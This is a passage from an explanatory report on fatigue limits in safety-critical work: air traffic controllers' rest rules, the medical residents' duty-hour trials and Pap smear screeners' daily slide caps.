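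The DGCA has told airlines to plan for full compliance from the end of March 2027 and has indicated that it will grant no more exemptions. Earlier deadlines have passed without full compliance, so the airlines have some reason to doubt this one. Meanwhile, on 22 November 2026, the pilots' federation asked the government to review whether SpiceJet, a struggling airline, has enough crew to operate its schedule within the duty limits (Patel, 2026, *Pilot body seeks curbs on SpiceJet flights amid financial concerns*). The federation wants the DGCA to cut the number of flights if SpiceJet can't show that it has the money and staff to fly the schedule safely.

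## Air traffic controllers: rest between shifts and time on position

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft on the ground and in the air to keep them a safe distance apart. Most American controllers work for the FAA, which both regulates their hours and has to staff their shifts. It lengthened their minimum rest between shifts in 2011 and again in 2024, and has since agreed to shorten part of it. It also limits their time on position.

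A controller's job resembles a reviewer's more than a pilot's does. In April 2024, the FAA published *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, a report by a panel of three sleep scientists. It describes how controllers monitor radar screens, predict where each aircraft will go and look for pairs that will come too close. Nearly all the traffic is normal. The panel reports that even experienced controllers can miss up to 10% of potential conflicts, citing research by Boag and colleagues on a conflict-detection task.

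Controllers also approve handoffs. Before an aircraft enters another controller's airspace, the first controller sends an electronic request and the second acknowledges it. Facilities may suspend the acknowledgement between midnight and 5 a.m. if one person is working alone and traffic increases. This saves work but removes a check between two people at the hours when both are most likely to make mistakes.

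The comparison is limited because controllers plan and give instructions as well as watch, and pilots repeat the instructions back, so both have a chance to catch an error before anyone acts on it. The panel also warns that when controllers have little to do, they may feel sleepiness that a busier shift would hide, and that more automation could make this worse.

### A working week that ends at night

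Many controllers who work nights follow a rotation of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift, called the 2-2-1. Each shift starts less than 24 hours after the one before, so five shifts fit into about four days and leave 80 hours free. The shift times below are examples, and the sleep figures are averages from logs that 95 volunteers at the Miami control centre kept for a 1995 FAA study.

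| Day | Shift | Time off beforehand | Sleep beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 15:00–23:00 | 80 hours | about 8 hours |
| Tuesday | 14:00–22:00 | 15 hours | about 8 hours |
| Wednesday | 07:00–15:00 | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| Thursday | 06:00–14:00 | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| Thursday night | 23:00–07:00 | 9 hours | 2.4 hours |

By 4 a.m. on Friday, a controller who got up at 5 a.m. on Thursday has slept 2.4 of the past 23 hours. Later studies found slightly more sleep before the midnight shift, with 3.5 hours in an FAA survey from 1999–2000 and 3.25 hours in a NASA study in 2012. Controllers sleep so little partly because their time off before this shift falls in the afternoon and evening, when the body clock promotes wakefulness. They also need some of that time to commute and eat.

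The FAA survey of more than 4,000 controllers suggests that they do not favor the 2-2-1, although government reports often call it popular because of the long break at the end. Of the respondents, 86.5% named fatigue or sleep problems as a disadvantage of their shift system, and those on the 2-2-1 complained most about the quick turnarounds. Controllers most often said they would prefer to stay on the same shift for weeks or months. These answers are about 25 years old, and the panel urged the FAA to survey controllers again.

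In the NASA study, 70% of controllers with regular midnight shifts had caught themselves about to doze off on duty in the previous year. Among all respondents, 18% reported an operational event, and 56% of those thought fatigue had contributed. The 56% figure is based on controllers' explanations of their own mistakes, so it does not show how many errors a different schedule would have prevented.

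In several FAA studies that compared performance directly, however, people did at least as well on the 2-2-1 as on the alternatives. The panel objects that the alternatives were tiring too. A 1973 study compared the 2-2-1 with five night shifts in a row, and later studies used rotations of eight- or ten-hour shifts whose start times moved later instead of earlier. These studies can't show how the 2-2-1 compares with a schedule designed to protect sleep.

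The panel's chair, Mark Rosekind, told reporters that seven in ten controllers may work this schedule, according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024), but the panel's data support that proportion only for controllers working overnight. On an average day in January 2024, 703 controllers worked overnight, and 487 of them (69%) had already worked a day shift that day. That is about 3,400 same-day turnarounds a week among 10,760 controllers, so at most about a third worked the full pattern in any one week.

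### Lexington, the sleeping controllers and the nine-hour rule

On 27 August 2006, the crew of Comair flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The only controller in the tower had finished a day shift the previous afternoon and returned nine hours later for a midnight shift. He told the NTSB that he had slept for about two hours in between.

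AVweb's *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines* links the crash to overworked controllers, but according to the FAA panel, the NTSB did not identify fatigue as a finding or a cause. The NTSB did ask the FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), to provide rest periods long enough for restorative sleep and to change the shift rotations that disrupt it.

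The FAA changed its rules after several controllers fell asleep at work in 2011. That March, two airliners landed at Reagan National Airport in Washington without help from the tower, where a supervisor working alone was asleep. The FAA ended single-controller night shifts in most circumstances and required at least nine hours off before a day shift.

The nine-hour rule did not apply before a midnight shift. The minimum there remained eight hours, so the worst turnaround in the 2-2-1 schedule did not change. In 2014, a committee of the Transportation Research Board, which advises the American government, concluded that the schedule still severely reduced controllers' cognitive performance on the midnight shift.

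### What the 2024 panel found

Several near-collisions involving airliners brought controller fatigue back to the FAA's attention in 2023. In *Statement from FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker*, Whitaker (2024) recalls hearing concerns about schedules when he toured control facilities in his first months as administrator. In December 2023, he commissioned the panel, whose members were Rosekind, Erin Flynn-Evans of NASA and Charles Czeisler of Harvard Medical School.

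The panel had ten weeks for its work, in which it visited four facilities and studied the pay records of 10,363 controllers. These records show when each controller started and stopped work during the first ten weeks of 2024. The FAA had no central record of planned schedules, because managers and union representatives negotiate them separately at each of its 313 facilities.

Most shifts complied with the limits. Of about 55,000 morning shifts, 562 (roughly 1%) began after less than nine hours off. Of about 33,600 midnight shifts that followed a day shift on the same date, 148 (0.4%) began after less than eight hours off. Across all operational shifts, 442 began after less than eight hours off, including 192 that began after less than four.

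Some of the individual cases were extreme:

- One controller worked from 05:30 to 15:30 and came back at 22:00 for a midnight shift.
- Another appeared to have had 50 minutes off between two eight-hour shifts.
- A third worked on all 70 days of the period, and all but one of those shifts were at night.

The 70-day run broke no rule, because FAA policies did not limit consecutive working days strictly enough to prevent it. About 18% of all runs of working days lasted six days, and 1,793 runs lasted seven or more.

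The violations matter less than what the rules allowed. Over the ten weeks, preventing every violation would have given 148 people a full eight hours off before a midnight shift. The other 33,463 shifts followed the rule, yet controllers usually worked them after about three hours of sleep.

The panel cautioned that pay records do not show why a shift started early, and that some of the short turnarounds may have involved training or office work instead of directing traffic. It also knew of no accident or error that had followed one of the violations.

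The panel's case for more rest depends on surveys of controllers and on laboratory research. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (Flynn-Evans, 2025), a set of slides on the panel's work, uses charts from Dawson and Reid and from Van Dongen and colleagues, who tested volunteers rather than controllers. There is strong evidence that controllers on the 2-2-1 schedule sleep too little, but no one has measured how many conflicts they miss as a result.

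The panel did no fatigue modelling of its own, but it urged the FAA to add a biomathematical model to its scheduling software, noting that airlines commonly use them. These models estimate how tired a crew will be, based on their likely sleep and the state of their body clocks. The FAA was not close to being able to add one. It had bought a scheduling tool for $17 million in 2010, but supervisors were still drawing up schedules by hand in March 2024.

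The report lists 58 possible improvements and gives priority to four. The panel wanted the FAA to:

- combine its fixed limits and its fatigue risk management system in one programme;
- find out why shifts had broken the limits, and prevent it from happening again;
- replace the 2-2-1 schedule;
- require enough time off before every shift, for example 10 to 12 hours, and possibly more before midnight shifts.

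### Twelve hours before a midnight shift, then ten

The FAA acted on the last of these immediately. Whitaker (2024) ordered at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift in *Updated Fatigue Rules*, a memorandum of 19 April. The order was to take effect within 90 days. The panel had suggested a range, so the separate 12-hour minimum for midnight shifts was Whitaker's decision. He also asked the FAA's safety office to explore regulations for the agency's controllers similar to those for pilots.

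NATCA objected that the FAA had not modelled the effect on already understaffed facilities. FlightGlobal's *FAA administrator orders longer rest periods for air traffic controllers* (2024) reports the union's fear that longer rest would leave gaps in the schedule, which controllers would have to fill by working overtime. The objection is serious because if one controller gets three more hours off before a night shift and another loses a day off to cover the gap, the rule has moved some of the fatigue to the second controller.

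The two sides reached an agreement in July, before negotiating the following year's schedules (FAA, 2024). It kept the minimums of 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before a midnight shift, added 12 hours off after a midnight shift, and limited consecutive overtime assignments. The panel's members welcomed the agreement and said it would address their four priorities. The announcement did not mention the 2-2-1 schedule, but the 12 hours off before a midnight shift made it very hard to run. A controller due at 23:00 would have to finish the day shift by 11:00, which means starting an eight-hour shift by 03:00.

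The FAA and NATCA later agreed to cut the rest before a midnight shift from 12 hours to 10. FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* reports that they expected to make the change in fiscal year 2026. The other rest periods stay the same, including the 12 hours after a midnight shift. The FAA says the 10-hour rest period matches industry standards, allows schedules to follow traffic more closely and makes busy evenings easier to staff.

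Ten hours is within the range the panel suggested and equals the minimum rest for airline pilots. The panel also advised taking the time of day into account and possibly requiring more rest before midnight shifts, but the new agreement doesn't require extra rest before those shifts.

The cut also makes the same-day turnaround practical again. A controller can work from 05:00 to 13:00, take 10 hours off and start a midnight shift at 23:00. The panel had heard that some day shifts already began at 05:00 or 06:00 to leave a long enough gap before the night shift. The controller gets two more hours off than under the old eight-hour minimum, but those hours fall in the middle of the day, when sleep is difficult, and the first shift requires getting up very early.

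The change was easy to make because these rest periods come from an FAA order and a union agreement. The federal regulation on controllers' hours is looser, limiting work to 10 hours in any 24 unless the controller has had at least eight hours of rest. The FAA needed only the union's consent to make the change for its own controllers, whereas it would have to change a regulation to relax Part 117 for pilots.

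### Time on position and breaks

The FAA's agreement with NATCA nominally limits controllers to two consecutive hours on position before a break. The panel supported having a limit and noted that the work requires breaks every 90 to 120 minutes. It asked the FAA to examine whether two hours is too long or too short, and whether the limit should vary with the type of facility and the time of day.

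Mackworth's clock test suggests that a two-hour limit on time on position is too long to prevent a decline in vigilance. Controllers' attention may hold up better because they have more to do than watch a pointer, but this should be measured in working facilities.

Britain's scheme for regulating controllers' hours also limited time on position to two hours, followed by a break of at least 30 minutes. Quiet units could extend the limit to four hours if they lengthened the break to an hour. This treats quiet work as less tiring than busy work, which may be wrong at night, when a lack of work makes it harder to stay awake. European Union rules require each air traffic service to set its own maximum time without a break.

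On midnight shifts, American controllers can take longer breaks, which the FAA calls recuperative. Two controllers often share the shift, and one handles all the traffic in their area while the other rests. They may not combine their positions until 90 minutes into the shift or 01:30, whichever is later. Both the break and the other controller's time working alone therefore fall largely in the circadian low.

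Controllers depend on these breaks to get through a night after so little sleep, but the panel found that the rules barely protected that time. The FAA set no minimum break length, and a supervisor could call a controller back early. If one of the two controllers was sick, the other might get almost no break. The FAA's order also prohibited sleep while a controller had assigned duties, and the panel thought this wording might discourage controllers from napping even on a break.

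In 2010, a working group recommended breaks of two and a half hours on midnight shifts, enough time for a nap and for the grogginess after it to wear off. The panel asked for a guaranteed minimum break that includes this recovery time, and for dark, quiet rooms with places to lie down. The July 2024 agreement promised procedures and training for using breaks better, but the announcement gave no minimum break length.

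### Fewer controllers and more time on position

In May 2026, the FAA lowered its estimate of how many certified controllers it needs from 14,633 to 12,563 (Cooper, 2026, *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe*). About 11,000 certified controllers were at work in April, with 4,000 more in training. The lower target alone reduced the shortfall in certified controllers from roughly 3,600 to about 1,600.

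The FAA expects controllers to spend more of each shift handling traffic. Average time on position could rise from around four hours per shift to more than five, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*. If every controller worked one shift, the old staffing target would provide about 58,500 hours on position at four hours each, while the new target would provide about 62,800 at five hours each, with 2,070 fewer controllers.

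The two-hour limit does not prevent this, because it caps each stretch on position, not the total. A controller who works five hours on position instead of four needs at least three stretches instead of two, and has three hours of an eight-hour shift left for breaks and other work instead of four. Controllers also use that remaining time for training and for testing new equipment, and the panel found that short-staffed facilities were already struggling to fit in the training.

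The FAA argues that better schedules will reduce overtime, which itself causes fatigue. Controllers worked 2.2 million hours of overtime in 2024, which cost $200 million. Each controller worked an average of 167 hours of overtime, roughly four times the 2013 figure and equivalent to about 21 extra eight-hour shifts. Many work six days a week. A 2025 National Academies of Sciences report attributed the overtime to inefficient scheduling and poor distribution of staff among facilities, but it also found that between 2013 and 2023 the FAA had hired only two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its staffing models.

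In its announcement of the plan, the FAA (2026) promises automated scheduling tools and a more accurate estimate of how long controllers are available for traffic. If the tools work, controllers could gain days off, which would reduce their sleep debt, but they would spend longer at the screen on the days they work. A day off is probably worth more to someone who has been working six-day weeks, but the gain depends on software that the FAA has tried and failed to introduce since 2010. If time on position increases before the software works, controllers will spend longer at the screen each shift and still work overtime.

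Hiring will take time to help because training a controller can take two years or more, some trainees drop out, and controllers must normally retire at 56. The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, slightly above its goal of 2,200.

In October 2026, the FAA and NATCA agreed on a 2.8% pay rise for controllers. Congress had made the money conditional on greater efficiency. AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (2026) reports that facilities will start to track employees' time and that local managers and union representatives will write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic. RTTNews' *US Air Traffic Controllers To Get 2.8% Pay Hike* (2026) adds that controllers will badge in and out. These records could help the FAA catch short turnarounds, which the panel had to reconstruct from payroll data. Scheduling by traffic is more of a risk to sleep, because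 it may put shifts at times that conflict with the body clock.

Under an FAA rule that took effect on 24 November 2026, a tower may hold an aircraft on the runway to await take-off clearance only if a supervisor is on duty who has no other position to work, according to IBTimes UK's *New FAA 'Line Up and Wait' Rule Hits Thanksgiving*. The FAA said that this would not affect airport operations, but a controller in Albuquerque agreed with a pilot who predicted delays. A tower that can't spare a supervisor has to stop using the procedure, which may delay aircraft, instead of having the supervisor do two jobs at once.

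## Medical residents: limits on shift length and four randomized trials

Much of the evidence for limiting the hours of pilots and air traffic controllers comes from laboratory studies, surveys and accident statistics. For medical residents, researchers have also tested shift limits in randomized trials in working hospitals. The four most important trials had conflicting results. Residents on shorter shifts made fewer serious errors in one trial and more in another. In the remaining two, letting hospitals schedule longer shifts made little measurable difference to deaths or complications.

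Most of a resident's work is examining patients, ordering drugs and carrying out procedures, rather than checking. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of residents' mistakes. The findings most relevant to reviewers concern reading test results and noticing that something is wrong.

### From the death of Libby Zion to the 28-hour shift

Libby Zion, aged 18, died in a Manhattan hospital in March 1984 while in the care of tired residents. The hospital had admitted her at 2 a.m., and an intern (a first-year resident) and a more senior resident had examined her separately. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* calls her death the tipping point for reform. New York State began restricting residents' hours in 1989, and other states followed.

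National limits came in 2003 from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residency programmes. *Perceptions of the 2011 ACGME duty hour requirements among residents* lists them:

- no more than 80 hours of work a week, averaged over four weeks;
- no more than 24 hours of continuous duty, plus up to six hours for transferring care;
- one day off in every seven;
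- overnight duty in the hospital no more than once every three nights.

Because the weekly limit applies to a four-week average, interns can exceed it for three weeks and still comply. In *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004) followed interns who worked about 85 hours a week for three weeks in intensive care. The interns had worked about 40 hours in a clinic the week before, so their four-week average was 74 hours, within the limit.

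In 2008, the National Academy of Medicine recommended that residents work no more than 16 hours without sleep. The ACGME adopted this limit in 2011 for interns only. More senior residents could still work up to 28 hours, including time to hand over patients. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, point out that the ACGME set no firm limit on workload alongside the shorter shifts and provided no money for extra staff. In 2017, after the first of the two large national trials, the ACGME removed the 16-hour cap and again allowed interns to work 24 to 28 hours at a stretch.

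The 2017 change still governs shift length. *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?*, a July 2026 review of the trials by the scheduling-software company Soon, treats it as the latest revision. An American resident may therefore work a shift twice as long as the longest flight duty period that Part 117 allows an airline pilot with a minimum crew, and may work 20 more hours a week than the pilot.

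Limits elsewhere are tighter. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reports that European rules cap the working week at 48 hours and shifts at about 13 hours. Some Israeli hospitals recently cut residents' shifts from 26 hours to 19.

### Tired doctors reading electrocardiograms

Research on residents' fatigue began with a checking task in 1971, when Friedman and two colleagues tested how well interns could find abnormal heart rhythms on electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports that the interns made almost twice as many errors after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep.

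Friedman's interns felt sadder and less energetic, and they judged that their thinking and perception had suffered. Van Dongen's volunteers, by contrast, noticed much less after two weeks of short nights.

A later study, *Diagnostic Reasoning for ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction (STEMI) Interpretation Is Preserved* (Kellogg, Coute and Garra, 2015), found no loss of accuracy after a night shift. It tested 23 third-year emergency residents, who each read ten difficult electrocardiograms and decided whether each patient needed an emergency procedure to open a blocked artery. They did this once in the daytime and once at the end of a night shift. Their median sleepiness rose from 30 to 72 on a 100-point scale, but their median accuracy was 70% both times.

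The design could have hidden some impairment, because every resident took the daytime test first and then saw the same ten traces at night, at least a month later. By then they had more training and may have remembered some of the traces. Accuracy on one abnormal rhythm fell from 70% to 35%, but with ten traces, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

The residents' task also differed from a reviewer's. Kellogg's residents knew that each trace belonged to a man with chest pain, and they had to decide about every one. That may have helped them concentrate for ten items. A reviewer who sees almost only harmless items has no such prompt, so the study offers little reassurance about long stretches of routine checking.

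Evidence from a wider range of tests suggests that lost sleep impairs performance. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. The effect was smaller in residents than in non-doctors. Residents may be used to working tired, or people who cope badly with lost sleep may avoid the profession. Either way, limits based on tests of the general public could rest on an overestimate of how badly a particular workforce will perform.

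### Boston: fewer errors on shorter shifts

Laboratory tests do not show whether tired doctors harm more patients, so Landrigan and colleagues ran a trial in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from July 2002 to June 2003. Twenty interns each worked three weeks in one unit on the hospital's traditional schedule and three weeks in the other on a shorter one. The researchers randomly assigned the schedules to the units.

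On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work of a unit. Each stayed overnight every third night and could be at work for 34 hours if a clinic followed. For the shorter schedule, the researchers split the long shift in two, so that one intern worked from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and another from 9 p.m. to 1 p.m. the next day. This required a fourth intern. Scheduled work fell from about 80 hours a week to just over 60.

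Doctors followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours and recorded suspected errors. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule an intern was working, then classified each case. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (one patient spending one day in the unit) on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. The difference was proportionally largest for diagnostic errors, which include mistakes in examining patients and in ordering or interpreting tests. Interns made 18.6 of these per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 3.3 on the shorter one. Diagnostic errors are the most similar to a reviewer's mistakes, but the study recorded only 27 of them. Medication errors were far more common and differed much less between the schedules (99.7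 against 82.5).

Lockley and colleagues measured sleep and attention in the same interns. On the shorter schedule, the interns worked 19.5 fewer hours and slept 5.8 more hours a week. Electrodes near the eyes recorded slow, rolling eye movements, which indicate a failure of attention in a person who is awake. At night, these movements were more than twice as frequent on the traditional schedule. The shorter schedule gave interns time for an afternoon nap before a night shift, and they reported taking one about 70% of the time.

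The result is limited because the observers knew which schedule each intern was working, and one hospital may not represent others. The trial was also too small to establish whether fewer patients came to harm, with only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in injuries caused by interns' errors. Across the two units as a whole, the rate of preventable injuries was practically the same on both schedules. The researchers changed the length of shifts, the weekly hours and the number of interns together, so the trial can't show what a 16-hour limit would achieve alone.

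### FIRST and iCOMPARE: what "noninferior" means

The two national trials instead tested whether hospitals could drop some of the limits without patients doing noticeably worse.

The first trial, FIRST (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees), covered 117 general surgery programmes, 151 hospitals and 138,691 patients between July 2014 and June 2015. *Longer Shifts for Surgical Residents are Safe for Patients* (2016), a press release from the lead investigator's university, Northwestern, describes the design. Half the programmes followed all the ACGME's rules. The other half could extend shifts, beyond 28 hours if necessary, but still had to observe the 80-hour week, the weekly day off and the limit of one night on call in three. The ACGME was one of the trial's three funders.

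According to Soon, 9.1% of patients in the flexible programmes and 9.0% of those in the standard ones died or had a serious complication within 30 days of an operation.

Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, reported the second trial, iCOMPARE, which involved 63 internal medicine programmes in the 2015–16 academic year. The flexible programmes had no limit on shift length and no required time off between shifts. The researchers used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to measure how 30-day mortality changed in each group from the year before the trial to the trial year.

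Both trials concluded that flexible rules were "noninferior", a term that is easy to misread. Before such a trial begins, the researchers choose a margin, the largest deterioration they are prepared to accept. They call the new policy noninferior if even the worst difference reasonably compatible with their data is within that margin. This means the policy is probably not worse by more than the margin, but it does not establish that the policy is equally safe.

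iCOMPARE used a noninferiority margin of one percentage point for mortality. Mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The flexible programmes improved by 0.4 points less, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.93 points, just inside the margin. A difference that large would mean about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients. The best estimate is well below that, but the trial could not rule out an effect large enough to matter to most hospitals.

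Soon also reports that iCOMPARE did not meet its noninferiority criterion for 30-day readmissions or for prolonged hospital stays. This leaves both outcomes unresolved. It isn't evidence of harm, because a trial can fail the test by being too imprecise. The headline of Northwestern's release calls longer shifts safe, which is a stronger claim than a noninferiority test can support.

The flexible rules also changed residents' sleep very little. In a substudy of 398 iCOMPARE interns who wore activity monitors for 14 days, those in flexible programmes slept 6.85 hours a day and those in standard programmes 7.03, a difference of about ten minutes. The flexible rules permitted long shifts but did not require them. If programmes made modest use of long shifts, or gave interns time to recover afterwards, the trial compared two fairly similar ways of working.

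### ROSTERS: more sleep, more patients and more errors

ROSTERS came closest to repeating the Boston trial on a larger scale. Between July 2013 and March 2017, Landrigan and colleagues studied six US children's intensive care units staffed by residents in their second year or above. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. The researchers chose the order at random and gave each unit four months to settle into a schedule before collecting data. They again used observers, for 72,102 hours, and reviewers who did not know the schedule.

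Residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter schedule and 79.0 on the longer one, although the researchers had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and periods, the rate was 53% higher on the shorter schedule. Errors rose at three hospitals, did not differ significantly at two and fell sharply at one.

Residents made more errors on the shorter schedule, although they were more rested. They worked 61.9 hours a week instead of 68.4 and slept 52.9 hours instead of 49.1. The share of 24-hour periods in which they slept less than four hours fell from 25% to 9%. *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* reports an average of 2.9 attentional failures on the shorter schedule and 6.8 on the longer one, where reaction times were also about 18% longer. More attentional failures were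 associated with more serious errors, as the researchers had expected, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the extra errors on the shorter schedule.

The average number of patients per resident also rose, from 6.7 to 8.8, which leaves about a quarter less time for each patient. Landrigan and colleagues cite evidence that safety may suffer when an intensive care doctor looks after more than seven patients. Errors increased only at the three hospitals with the heaviest workloads at the start, and fell only at the hospital with the lightest.

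When the researchers adjusted for patients per resident, the result reversed. The relative risk of a serious error on the shorter schedule was 0.54, which means 46% fewer errors than on the longer one. This estimate is weak evidence because it depended heavily on how they entered workload into the model. Dividing the workloads into four groups gave a relative risk of 0.74, and dividing them into three gave 1.32, which would again mean more errors on the shorter schedule. The paper on attention gives an adjusted ratio of 0.48, but it uses data from the same trial, so it does not independently confirm the first estimate.

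The unadjusted figure shows what happened when these hospitals shortened shifts and let each resident's patient load grow, while the adjusted figure is meant to estimate what would have happened if the load had stayed the same. The unadjusted figure is relevant to a hospital that can't hire more residents, because it includes the effect of the extra patients. For a hospital that can hire more, the Boston trial is a better guide, because it added an intern to keep the workload constant.

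### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Main outcome | Longer or flexible shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2002–03 | Serious errors by interns per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| FIRST, 2014–15 | Death or serious complication within 30 days | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| iCOMPARE, 2015–16 | Change in 30-day mortality | −0.1 points | −0.5 points |
| ROSTERS, 2013–17 | Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

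Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* separates errors without consequences from outcomes such as preventable harm and death, and few errors lead to those outcomes. In the Boston trial, interns made 267 serious errors across both schedules. Someone intercepted 141 before they reached the patient, 84 reached the patient without detectable harm, and 42 caused an injury. A substantial change in the number of errors could therefore have almost no visible effect on mortality, especially among patients who are already very ill.

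The outcome that matters more depends on the job. Hospitals ultimately want to prevent deaths and complications, and if later checks catch most errors, they have good reason not to worry about every one. When the tired person is the last check, the number of missed errors is the more relevant measure, because nobody will correct them later.

The long-shift schedules also differed in how demanding they were. Boston's interns worked about 85 hours a week and stayed overnight every third night, whereas the ROSTERS residents worked 68 hours and stayed every fourth or fifth night. With shorter shifts, the Boston interns slept about 50 minutes more a day, the ROSTERS residents about 33, and the interns in iCOMPARE's standard programmes only about ten. Hospitals have more to gain from replacing an extreme schedule than from adjusting a moderate one.

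Staffing is the most plausible reason why the two trials that counted errors came to opposite conclusions. Other differences could also explain it, because the doctors in ROSTERS were more experienced, their patients were children, and the six hospitals organised the shorter schedule in their own ways. The researchers had not set out to test workload and describe their analysis of it as exploratory.

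### What the larger body of research adds

Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts, eight of them randomized. When they pooled the studies of limits of 16 hours or less, the odds of dying within 30 days were 16% lower after the change. But nearly all the studies were observational, and many compared a hospital or a country before and after a reform, so the results could also reflect other improvements in medical care over time. When they looked at limits of any length and left out studies lasting more than five years, the association disappeared outside surgery. The randomized trials showed no significant effect on mortality.

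The evidence for protecting residents themselves is more consistent, although much of it is self-reported. In a survey of 2,737 interns that Soon describes, the odds of a car crash were 2.3 times as high after an extended shift as after a shorter one. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* found that in months when interns worked five or more extended shifts, they were more likely to fall asleep during surgery or while talking to patients, and they reported more mistakes that harmed patients. The interns were not randomly assigned to their shifts, and people who have made a mistake may be quick to blame fatigue.

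The review by Daitch and colleagues includes a study of the 2011 rules in which shorter shifts and working weeks for interns were associated with 24% fewer car crashes and more than 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments. Another study in the review found changes in emergency doctors' thinking after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift, which gives a rough idea of when the danger begins.

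### The objection from handoffs

Surgeons' main objection to short shifts is that they force doctors to hand over responsibility for patients to colleagues at bad moments. Karl Bilimoria, who led the FIRST trial, argued in Northwestern University's release that badly timed handoffs risk losing critical information. In the trial, 7.0% of surgical residents in programmes with flexible hours reported leaving during an operation, compared with 13.2% in standard programmes, and 32.0% reported handing off a patient with active problems, compared with 46.3%.

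Earlier evidence from New York supports the objection. According to *Does our sleep debt affect patients’ safety?*, hospital deaths did not change after the state limited residents' hours, but complications increased. Another study found more complications when a colleague was covering for the patient's usual resident. A tired doctor who knows the patient may sometimes do better than a rested one who doesn't. But those studies did not randomly assign patients, and a before-and-after comparison can reflect other changes in the hospitals.

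The trials that observed errors suggest that the risk from extra handoffs is manageable. In Boston, splitting the long shift created more handoffs, but errors still fell. The researchers had tried to make handoffs safer by scheduling an hour of overlap each evening, providing a template for the notes and asking a senior resident to supervise. These measures worked only partly. Interns never fully adopted the template, and some night interns knew little about patients a colleague had admitted during the day. In ROSTERS, evening handoffs increased at all six hospitals, but errors increased at only three. If handoffs were the main cause of the increase in errors, the results should have been more uniform.

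The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is the I-PASS study, which Amy Starmer and colleagues published in 2014. They trained residents to cover the same points every time: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the tasks to be done and what to do if things go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the essentials. The researchers recorded fewer medical errors after the training than before it, which suggests that hospitals can make handoffs safer without keeping a tired doctor at work. The study did not vary shift length, so it can't show whether better handoffs would have prevented the extra errors in ROSTERS, where each unit already had an established handoff process.

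Better handoffs also don't solve the staffing problem. As Landrigan and colleagues noted in 2004, any cut in hours means either more patients per doctor or more handoffs. A hospital that hires enough doctors to keep the workload constant can shorten shifts and concentrate on making the handoffs safe. Without enough doctors, shorter shifts will give residents more sleep but also more patients to look after, as happened in the ROSTERS hospitals.

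## Pap smear screeners: a legal cap on slides per day

In American laboratories, a cytotechnologist, the technician who examines Pap smear slides first, may examine no more than 100 in 24 hours. The laboratory must set a lower limit for anyone who can't work accurately at that rate. This rule limits workload directly. The limit on hours in the ROSTERS trial did not, and each resident ended up with more patients when the hospitals shortened shifts.

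A Pap smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix that a laboratory checks for cancer and for changes that can lead to it. One specimen usually contains 30,000 to 200,000 cells, according to the professional society for clinical pathology (ASCP, 1999). Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, describes how the cytotechnologist moves the slide in small steps under a microscope, so that at least one abnormal cell, if there are any, will cross the narrow field of view for long enough to be recognised.

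If a slide looks abnormal to the cytotechnologist, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue) examines it and makes the diagnosis, so a false alarm can be corrected. If the cytotechnologist misses an abnormality, the laboratory usually reports a normal result, because laboratories routinely re-examine only about 10% of slides judged normal.

Most slides are normal. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) reports that in the trial of one screening machine, 7.3% of slides had at least borderline changes and 1.5% had more serious, high-grade changes. Someone who called every slide in that trial normal without looking would have been right about 93% of the time. Gill warns that high-output laboratories can easily mistake this accuracy for skill.

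### The 1987 reports on "Pap mills"

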